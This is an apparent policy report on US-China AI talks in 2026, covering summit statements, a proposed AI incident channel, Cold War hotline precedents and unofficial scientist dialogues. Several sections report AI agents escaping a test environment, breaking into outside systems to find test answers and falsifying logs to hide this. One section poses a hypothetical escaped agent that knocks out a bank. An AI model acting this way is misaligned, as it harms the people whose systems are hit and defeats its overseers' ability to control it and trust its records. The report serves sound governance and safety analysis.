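| Human control, Shenzhen | Bessent: people involved in any military decision, no autonomous "major military actions" | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" |
| Written text of the military agreement | None | None |

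Most of these differences are small. The two September texts match so closely that officials must have worked on them together, and both promise the same dialogue and channel.

The difference over the name could matter later. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the wording. The administration now uses SI for all AI, so the two texts cover the same things. But if American regulators defined super intelligence as only the most powerful systems, Beijing might count an accident with a lesser model as an "AI incident" when Washington did not consider it an "SI incident".

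The two dates also set different deadlines, so an exchange in October would have met the American deadline but missed the Chinese one. China's commerce ministry gave a third, "before the end of November".

Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments thus disagreed about the wider purpose of their talks, as they had in Geneva. Bessent said future sessions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state actors.

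### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10, Bessent said the United States hoped the next leaders' summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US government tightened its chip controls six days later.

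On November 19, Trump and Xi met for an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit. According to Xinhua, as reported in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks. The Chinese readout didn't mention chips, and the White House had not yet published its own when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

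Bessent said on CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", Mint reported. The agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA.

If both leaders meant it, this goes well beyond Lima, because it would cover drones, ships and missiles as well as nuclear weapons. But Bessent's sentence contains two rules, one for any military decision and one only for major actions, and he did not say what counts as major. It is also unclear what a person has to do to be "involved". An officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in every decision, but has an average of only 18 seconds to make each one.

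Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. Liao said that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI. A promise that doesn't define those limits does little to reduce this danger, because commanders would be most tempted to rely on AI in a crisis, when the promise would matter most.

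Bessent may have accurately reported a firm understanding, or he may have described a few friendly remarks as an agreement. Xi's published words are compatible with both. A Chinese text that repeated the military rule would settle the question, as the Chinese summary did after the Lima meeting.

### Whether the November exchange took place

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a separate AI session in November. The promise may still have been kept loosely, since the Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, where the presidents discussed AI. But the Chinese commerce ministry had promised the next meeting of the dialogue that He and Bessent lead, and an hour between presidents with many other subjects to cover is a poor substitute.

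The two governments publicized the first meeting of another new body, their Board of Trade, which makes this silence more significant. The board met by video on November 13, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting on the day of the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials may have discussed AI privately in Shenzhen, but neither government has said who took part in any such talks or what they covered.

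Veja reported on the day of the summit that the governments would settle the details of the incident channel within days, but no announcement seems to have followed.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government appears to have announced an AI agenda for it.

### Talks that include other powers

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen. It seemed a good opportunity to extend the Lima statement to Russia, the other country with a very large nuclear arsenal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February 2026, and all three leaders spoke about preventing nuclear war.

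Trump, Xi and Putin don't seem to have taken the opportunity to address AI at their summit. The Ukrainian news site Fraza's summary of their joint statement lists strategic stability, reform of the United Nations, oil and gas production, and the immunity of officials from international courts, but not AI. Analysts had expected no major agreements because the three leaders disagreed so much on Ukraine, Iran, nuclear weapons and trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

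China has had more success bringing smaller countries together. Xi's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began work in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy, Roytburg writes. It emphasizes sharing AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. The organization may give China more influence over AI rules, but it can't do much about the race between China and the US because the US is not a member.

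### How well the talks have done

The record is easier to judge against tests chosen in advance: whether the talks continued without long breaks, whether they produced written commitments, whether either government changed its conduct, and whether the channel would survive a crisis.

The talks had little continuity before May 2026 and have had more since. Twenty-eight months passed between the sessions in Geneva and New York, and the two sides had to start again with different people because the Treasury had taken over from Biden's security officials. Beginning in May 2026, the presidents met three times in about six months. But the AI dialogue depends on a trade relationship whose current truce expires on January 10, 2027, and on two leaders who emphasize their friendship. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but the United States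 will have a new president in 2029.

The few written commitments are the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons, a vaguer one about military AI, and the September promises of a dialogue and a channel. None includes definitions or a way to check compliance. The broadest promise, on human involvement in military decisions, is the only one that nobody wrote down, which is odd because officials usually write down what they want the other side to remember.

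There is no public evidence that either government has changed a weapons program, delayed a model or altered a training run because of the talks. The Lima statement could still be working without any visible effect, since a country that already keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons doesn't have to change anything to comply.

China takes extreme AI risks more seriously than it did in 2024. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for such risks and obtained results that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, called similar to his company's. The seven hours of talks in Geneva probably had little to do with this change, because the models had become much more alarming in the meantime.

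Nobody knows yet whether the channel would survive a crisis, because no AI incident has set the two governments against each other. The closest test came in November, when new chip rules took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, and Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, but the summit still went ahead cheerfully.

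Frightening events have helped the talks so far. Mythos revived the idea of a channel in the spring, and the summer's break-ins by AI agents may have helped put runaway agents on the agenda. But these systems were American, so neither government had reason to blame the other for them. If a Chinese agent shut down an American hospital network, or the reverse, the first question would be whether somebody had done it on purpose.

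### A modest start or an empty form

Close observers of these talks interpret the record in two ways. Singer, a fellow at Carnegie, agrees that Geneva produced no meaningful progress but thinks 2026 offered a much better chance, because both sides now worry about extreme risks. He wants narrow talks about how to test models for those risks, with AI companies helping to decide what is safe to share. He opposes trading chips for safety promises and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. On this view, the first texts can be expected to be short and vague.

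George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the US and China may want to start with something fairly easy, such as farm goods, because this can build trust for later. He considers AI and chips much harder.

Remler is more wary. He doesn't oppose talks, but he wants the United States to enter them with "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests". The worry in Washington is that China will win concessions by pleading that it is behind. Many American officials now believe it did this when it joined the World Trade Organization, and again in cybersecurity talks under Barack Obama. Some people at Anthropic, which supports diplomacy with China, similarly fear that Beijing could use talks to constrain American companies while they are ahead.

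Before the September summit, Harding (2026), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposed a stricter standard in *Xi Comes to Washington*. Harding wanted to judge the summit by whether China had made measurable progress on its earlier commitments and whether Trump had kept American leverage. The AI promises can't meet the first test because they contain nothing to measure, which is as much the fault of the American drafters as of the Chinese. The second is easier to meet, since the United States appears to have given up nothing for the AI dialogue and tightened its chip rules after agreeing to it.

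That last fact also answers part of the skeptics' case. If the talks are a Chinese trap, the trap hasn't worked so far. The skeptics' stronger complaint is that the talks have restrained nobody, which is true up to December 2026. The case for a modest start depends on what the dialogue does next, and the first step was supposed to be a meeting in November. The two governments could easily have published a short account of such a meeting, with its date, participants and agenda.

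## A channel for reporting AI incidents

Presidents who meet four times a year can agree at a summit that people should control AI, but their governments also need a channel for explaining incidents at any hour. If an American AI system accidentally stopped a Chinese bank's computers, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident before Beijing responded as if to an attack. The American proposal of September 2026 covered this case, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Each side would tell the other if an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack, and would also warn of rogue AI agents anywhere in the world.

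Trump and Xi agreed on a channel that month, but the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

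### An escaped agent and a bank

Suppose an American lab is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent gets out of the lab's systems and, while looking for something that would help it finish the test, knocks out the payment system of a bank in Shanghai.

The bank probably notices first, because its payments are failing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but didn't know at first whose it was, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*. The bank's engineers would have the same problem, because they might trace the intruder to rented servers in the United States that any of an escaped agent, a criminal or an American intelligence agency could have used.

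The bank calls its regulator, and within hours officials in Beijing are discussing a possible American attack. Washington may still know nothing, because the lab first has to notice that its agent is missing, work out where it went and decide to tell the government, probably after talking to its lawyers. If it does, it will most likely contact CAISI, which already tests models for the major American labs.

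A useful first notice could fit on one page. It would give the time the agent escaped, the internet addresses it used, whether the lab has shut it down, how the bank can recognize any copies still running, and the name of an engineer to call.

Chinese officials could quickly check some of this by comparing the times and addresses with the bank's records and seeing whether the intrusion stopped when the Americans said it had. A match would show that the Americans had found the right system and could control it, but not that the event was an accident, because an American agency that had launched the attack would know the same details. The agent's behavior is somewhat better evidence. An intruder that ignored the money and searched for the answers to a test looks more like an escaped experiment than a spy, although a careful spy could imitate one. Even an honest notice could be wrong, because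 a lab may not be able to rely on its own records. The agents in the July incident falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

The lab may want to stay silent because it could lose customers and face lawsuits. The US government may want to as well if it thinks nobody will trace the agent. But silence is a bad gamble when the victim is likely to find out anyway. The Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and its silence made people more suspicious of what it said next.

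Washington would benefit from lying if it really were attacking the bank and wanted Beijing to hold back for a few hours. But to be convincing, the notice would have to help the bank remove the intruder, which would spoil the attack. A detailed notice is therefore a costly signal in the sense described earlier, while a vague one is cheap talk.

The channel's value depends heavily on the labs, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Beijing initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely, and expects Washington to send a prompt, useful notice after 80% of accidents and 20% of attacks. A notice then raises the probability that the incident was an accident from 50% to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%. Now suppose American labs often fail to detect what their agents have done, so that only 30% of accidents lead to a prompt notice. A notice then raises the probability to only 60%,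 and silence lowers it to only 47%, so Beijing learns very little either way.

The greatest danger arises if the Chinese government expects to be told about accidents quickly and an American lab is slow to detect one of its own. Beijing would then take the silence as a sign of guilt, even though the lab did not yet know about the accident.

### Would the July incident have qualified?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the models had also entered at least one other company's systems.

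Whether either government would have owed the other a notice depends on how the channel defines an incident. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose covering sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and that require "an urgent large-scale response". Their definition leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

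| Proposed test | July 2026 break-in | Shanghai bank |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to national security (US proposal) | Doubtful | Yes, if the bank is large |
| Unauthorized access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan) | Probably not | Yes |
| Danger requiring an urgent large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Probably not | Depends on how far the failure spreads |

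The July incident was too small to report by most of these tests, and the two companies known to have been hit weren't Chinese, but there is still a good case for reporting it. The agents chose their targets because of what they were looking for, and next time that might be on a Chinese server. Also, no one knew in July how far the problem went. On July 28, OpenAI said its review had so far found nothing else as severe. Two weeks later, it discovered that one of its agents had entered an Australian government health website in June.

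A low threshold would produce many notices. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents got into outside systems, according to The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal*. If every such case triggered an alert in Beijing, officials there would soon ignore them. Elmgren and Koh suggest three tiers of use, which could solve this. The July incident could go in a routine report that needs no reply, while the bank's failure would justify waking officials.

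Officials also need a test they can apply quickly. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* finds that thresholds tied closely to legal language can be impractical under time pressure, and recommends choosing measurable substitutes in advance. For example, a two-hour outage of a payment system could stand in for "serious economic harm". The two governments could negotiate the length of the outage now, rather than during an incident.

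### How fast, and who has to report first

In the Australian case, the agent entered the website on June 18, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, and it took another 30 days to tell the agency that ran the website, emailing a public inbox on September 10 that researchers normally use to report security flaws, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Five days later, on September 15, the agency told Australia's signals intelligence agency, which is responsible for cyberdefense.

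A line between governments could have shortened only the last of these delays, and Australia, as an American ally, already had plenty of ways to call Washington. Better monitoring inside the company would have shortened the first delay, and a legal duty to report might have shortened the second. Triolo therefore thinks both governments first need rules that make their big AI companies report serious incidents to domestic authorities. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but don't want to wait for it, because setting up the channel will take time too. China has started to plan for such events, and its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

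OpenAI had a respectable reason for waiting 30 days. It wanted to finish its investigation and give the Australians a detailed account, though it now says it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A rule could remove the choice between speed and detail by requiring a brief alert within hours and a full account within weeks. The alert would sometimes be wrong, so both sides would have to accept corrections without treating them as proof of bad faith.

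Companies may report less if they expect punishment. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for a joint American and Chinese system, argues that reports should be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties because the two countries distrust each other. But a company can ignore a voluntary system when an incident is most embarrassing, and few governments would promise not to punish a company that had shut down a bank. Australia's prime minister warned OpenAI of legal consequences even though no medical records seem to have been exposed. A reasonable compromise would be to punish late reporting more heavily than the accident itself.

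A channel that relies on reports from labs works poorly for open-weight models. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and loses control of it, the Chinese developer has no logs and may learn of the incident from the news. The channel would therefore cover American companies better than Chinese ones, and American officials are likely to notice the imbalance.

### Warning a rival without arming it

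An AI agent usually gets into a bank through a flaw in the bank's software, and American banks may use the same software. If Washington described the flaw to Beijing, Chinese hackers could exploit it before American companies fixed their systems. Beijing would face the same risk if it described a flaw to Washington.

After the July break-in, OpenAI privately reported the flaws its models had found to the software's maker. A channel could follow this practice. The notice to Beijing would describe how to recognize and block the intruder, and the software's maker would send a repair to all its customers at once. The Shanghai bank may still have to shut down the affected system until the repair arrives. American officials might also worry about a Chinese rule, in force since 2021, that requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours.

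A notice also reveals something about the model's abilities. An agent that broke into a well-defended bank must be very good at hacking, and the other government will want to know which company made it. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts about the incident and exclude intelligence and arguments over blame. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

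### What Washington and Moscow learned

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by commercial telegram. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping that the messenger wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

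The hotline was meant to prevent misunderstandings as well as to speed up communication. An American working paper of December 1962, described by Miller (2020), warned that each side could mistake the other's accidents or unauthorized acts for deliberate ones, and that such a mistake in a crisis could lead to a rapid and disproportionate response. AI agents raise almost exactly the same worry.

The closest precedent for the bank scenario came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were going to help the ship. The Soviet government could verify this by watching the planes, but an agent inside a bank's computers is much harder to watch.

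In 1971 the two governments added an agreement to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons and of some planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests copying it for AI, with notice of accidents and advance notice of large training runs and new military systems. The advance notices would reveal much more than accident reports, so they would be harder to agree on.

Nobody can say how many crises the hotline prevented, because most of the messages are classified, as Ruhl notes, and we can't know what would have happened without it. *Call me maybe*, a review for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence that hotlines work and much uncertainty.

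The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 looks like a clearer success. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed, blocked and sometimes hit each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals and not to simulate attacks by aiming their guns at the other side's ships. The two navies also met regularly to go over what had gone wrong. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

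That was an official's judgment rather than a published count, and the agreement may not have been the only cause. The two governments signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in the same week, as relations between them were generally improving. The American fleet was shrinking as the Vietnam War wound down, so there were fewer ships to collide with, and Soviet captains were becoming more used to the open ocean. The agreement also didn't stop deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest their passage through waters that Moscow claimed.

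Even so, the American National Security Commission on AI proposed a similar agreement for autonomous weapons, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's military, has cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing competition with the United States, according to Ruhl. The 1972 agreement's routine meetings may be the part most worth copying. Its rules for captains are less help because AI agents, unlike warships, don't fly flags that show which country they belong to.

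### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China already have two publicly known crisis lines, a hotline between the capitals since 1998 and a defense telephone link since 2008. Their record is poor. American calls on the hotline went unanswered after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, according to Elmgren and Koh, and again in April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

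The newer line did no better in two later crises. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. Even when both sides want to talk, setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice, so the bank in Shanghai would have been down for two days by the time they spoke.

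Beijing had reasons not to pick up. Silence shows anger, and a Chinese officer may not be allowed to say anything until the leadership has decided what happened. Chinese strategists have also compared crisis lines to seat belts for speeding drivers, arguing that the Americans would take more risks near China's coast if they could always call afterwards. This argument has some merit, and it applies to AI too. A lab might be less careful with its agents if it knew that diplomats could ease tensions after one escaped.

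The defense link has reportedly helped at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly assured his Chinese counterpart that there would be no surprise. The call worked because the Chinese side was frightened and wanted to hear from him. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, by contrast, Beijing believed that it was the injured party and that the facts were already clear enough.

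### Trust first or practice first

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is unrealistic at this stage. They want government experts to meet regularly to compare ways of testing models, and would leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. The unanswered calls support their view, because China had agreed to both hotlines and had the equipment but lacked the will to use them.

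Others think the practice has to come before trust. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) likewise holds that practical cooperation can coexist with competition. The Cold War supports this view, since the two superpowers didn't trust each other in 1963. Their operators tested the hotline around the clock so that operating it would already be routine when a president needed it.

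Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body that would meet regularly, agree on definitions, exchange information and review each incident afterwards. It is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. The model is awkward because more than 20 years of practice did not stop China from canceling those meetings, among others, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

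Elmgren and Koh hope to reduce this risk by putting civilian agencies in charge. They suggest that the State Department, which already runs a center for exchanging nuclear notices, handle the American side, with CAISI supplying the technical staff. China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could do the same work there. This would probably help with speed and expertise, but it wouldn't protect the channel from political disputes. In August 2022 China also suspended civilian talks on climate change and on fighting the drug trade.

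The two views differ less than they seem to. MacCarthy and Schonander would accept a commitment to make contact outside scheduled meetings in urgent cases, which is most of what a basic incident channel requires. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes signing any limits on AI, also supports crisis channels because they wouldn't constrain American developers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about red lines, and a channel can start without them.

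The channel does need a limited kind of trust, in that each side must believe the other's notices are usually accurate. Routine use can create that belief, because each side can check the notices against what later turns out to be true. After 20 accurate reports of minor incidents, an official in Beijing would have some reason to believe the 21st, even if the official still thought Washington wanted to dominate the world. But someone has to run the channel between emergencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

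The two governments could start with incidents that are already public. Washington could send Beijing a short technical account of the July and Australian break-ins, and Beijing could reply with an account of a Chinese case. Neither government would reveal much, and the people who might one day have to explain a bank failure to the other side would get to know each other.

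## Talks among scientists and former officials

Some of the Americans and Chinese who might have to explain an AI accident to each other have been meeting for years, though few work for their governments. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, and a security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They have met about once every six months, through a pandemic and three American presidential terms. The governments' own AI talks stopped for 28 months after Geneva.

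### What unofficial talks can do

A retired diplomat can informally ask whether Beijing could accept foreign inspectors in its data centers, and both governments can ignore the answer if they don't like it. The same question from a serving diplomat would sound like an offer. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) describes Brookings' talks with Tsinghua as a place to test ideas before governments have settled their positions, and says the talks have survived because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Scientists can also bring technical knowledge that official delegations may lack, as China's did in Geneva.

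Because nobody in these talks can commit a government, nobody can send a costly signal either. A professor who promises restraint gives up nothing.

Unofficial talks matter most when official ones have stalled. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials and experts agreed that unofficial talks were often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They had an interest in thinking so, since they were taking part in such talks themselves, but the two governments had not held an official AI session for 17 months.

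### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in 2023, and the nonprofit Safe AI Forum has hosted the later ones with partners. The dates, proposals and lists of signatories come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

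| Meeting | Signatories | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 31, 2023 | 19 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 10–11, 2024 | 24 | Five red lines; registration of powerful models and large training runs |
| Venice, September 5–8, 2024 | 31 | Emergency plans agreed among governments; proof of safety before release; funds for research on verification |
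| Shanghai, July 22–25, 2025 | 32 | Mandatory safety tests; red lines that others can verify; systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing meeting produced the most specific text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its five red lines are:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help.
- No system should act to increase its own power unduly.
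- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within these limits, and asked companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

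Three of the red lines are very strict because they bar AI systems from having an ability, not just from using it. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that current models have reached or nearly reached the cyberattack line, yet companies still sell them or give them away.

One signatory was Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, which now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The company may intend to keep people in charge, but self-training is a strange goal for a firm whose chief executive signed the first red line.

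In Venice the scientists discussed how to enforce red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be about to cross a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to give its own government a quantitative argument that the model was safe, and independent experts might have to approve it before training could continue.

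Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the Shanghai statement treats deception by AI as a present danger, whereas the earlier statements had mostly described future risks. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the statement, met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official summaries of those conversations don't identify the risks discussed. The organizers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but no statement from it seems to have appeared.

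### Former officials and industry experts

The Brookings-Tsinghua talks are quieter and deal mostly with military AI. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), two private foundations paid for the talks and the teams met in neutral countries. The participants found early that they lacked shared definitions, so they spent several years on a glossary of AI terms, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped show where the two sides actually disagreed about risks. The glossary hasn't yet given the two governments a common vocabulary, and two years after it was published they could not agree on a name for the technology.

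The digital economy dialogue includes more people from industry. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held its eighth round in Beijing on October 28–31, 2025. The two delegations recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. They also wanted leading labs and safety experts to hold a separate dialogue on loss of control that would continue whatever happened between the governments.

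Part of their report discusses a translation problem. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so an agreement on "AI safety" could cover a model that resists shutdown or one that outputs forbidden political opinions. The delegations thought that test results both countries could read and use were a more realistic goal than identical standards.

### Did the Lima statement come from unofficial talks?

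The best evidence that such talks have influenced governments is that Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima in November 2024, endorsed the principle that people should control nuclear launches. At an event two months later, Brookings (2025) said participants in its dialogue had already agreed on this principle, and was "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed it.

The unofficial talks seem to have come early enough to influence Lima. In *Why the US and China Should Work Together on AI*, an opinion piece apparently written between the Geneva talks and Lima, Spadaccini noted that both sides in earlier unofficial talks had generally accepted that AI shouldn't control the use of nuclear weapons. The participants also had government connections through people such as Fu Ying, the former vice minister who founded the Tsinghua center.

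But the governments could easily have reached the same sentence without them. The United States had already adopted the rule for its own arsenal in its 2022 nuclear posture review. Before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with Beijing, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Another expert told the same outlet that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on the point.

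New Hampshire Public Radio reported that China had never made the statement before, so the unofficial talks are more likely to have mattered in Beijing. Chinese diplomats may have found it easier to accept a principle that Chinese scholars had already checked for hidden disadvantages. Nobody in the Chinese government has publicly said that this happened, so the only evidence is the timing and the organizers' own account. The talks plausibly helped, but there is little reason to think they were necessary.

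The incident channel has a similar history. In September 2024, the scientists in Venice asked governments to plan for reporting incidents. In July 2025, more than a year before Washington proposed the channel, experts from several countries held a workshop in Shanghai on crisis coordination. By the time of Washington's proposal, however, American AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which gave officials a much more direct reason to want a channel.

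The closest parallel to the red lines is in the work of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which hosted the 2025 IDAIS meeting and whose researchers had signed the Venice statement. Concordia AI, which helped write the lab's risk framework, says the framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. The lab then tested 18 leading models against them. It seems likely that the talks had some influence on the lab's work, because the same people were involved, though Western companies had also published similar frameworks.

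### What rivals could safely discuss

Two studies from 2025 examined which subjects the countries could work together on. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum was a leading coauthor of both, so they aren't independent of the IDAIS meetings.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that governments, companies and others had written mainly for audiences at home. They read the texts line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two authors then separately judged whether the countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled any disagreements by discussion.

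The overlap was strong on transparency and reliability, on using AI to improve safety, and on consulting outside groups. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and the licensing of models, and weak on privacy, liability and controls on chips or data. So the two sides agreed most about ordinary product safety and less about catastrophe. An evaluation by a Chinese state think tank, for instance, classed hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content. The American documents focused more on whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon, and they discussed AI that evades human control far more often.

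The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and the results are now out of date. The American side of the comparison relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. On the Chinese side, TC260 has since published its 2026 framework, which warns about loss of control. A new comparison would probably find China closer to the old American position on loss of control, and the United States further from it.

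Joint research could help a rival even when it addresses a shared concern. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined what could go wrong with each of four kinds of safety research. The ratings below summarize their judgments, which are based on argument rather than experiment.

| Research area | Makes AI more powerful? | Helps the rival in particular? | Exposes secrets? | Allows sabotage? |
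|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possibly, about chips and data centers | Yes, through hidden flaws that help a cheater |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Very little | Very little, if they avoid security topics | Not directly, but a state could bend the rules its way |
| Shared infrastructure | Possibly | Possibly, but both sides could see it | Sometimes | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
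| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Yes, for some methods | Yes, on subjects such as hacking | Yes, in joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are the easiest places to start. They are cautious about evaluations, although many people want the two governments to begin by comparing tests. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to draw out its full ability, and the methods they use may also improve it for other purposes. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The governments could avoid most of this problem by discussing which abilities to test for and what score should cause alarm, without sharing their methods.

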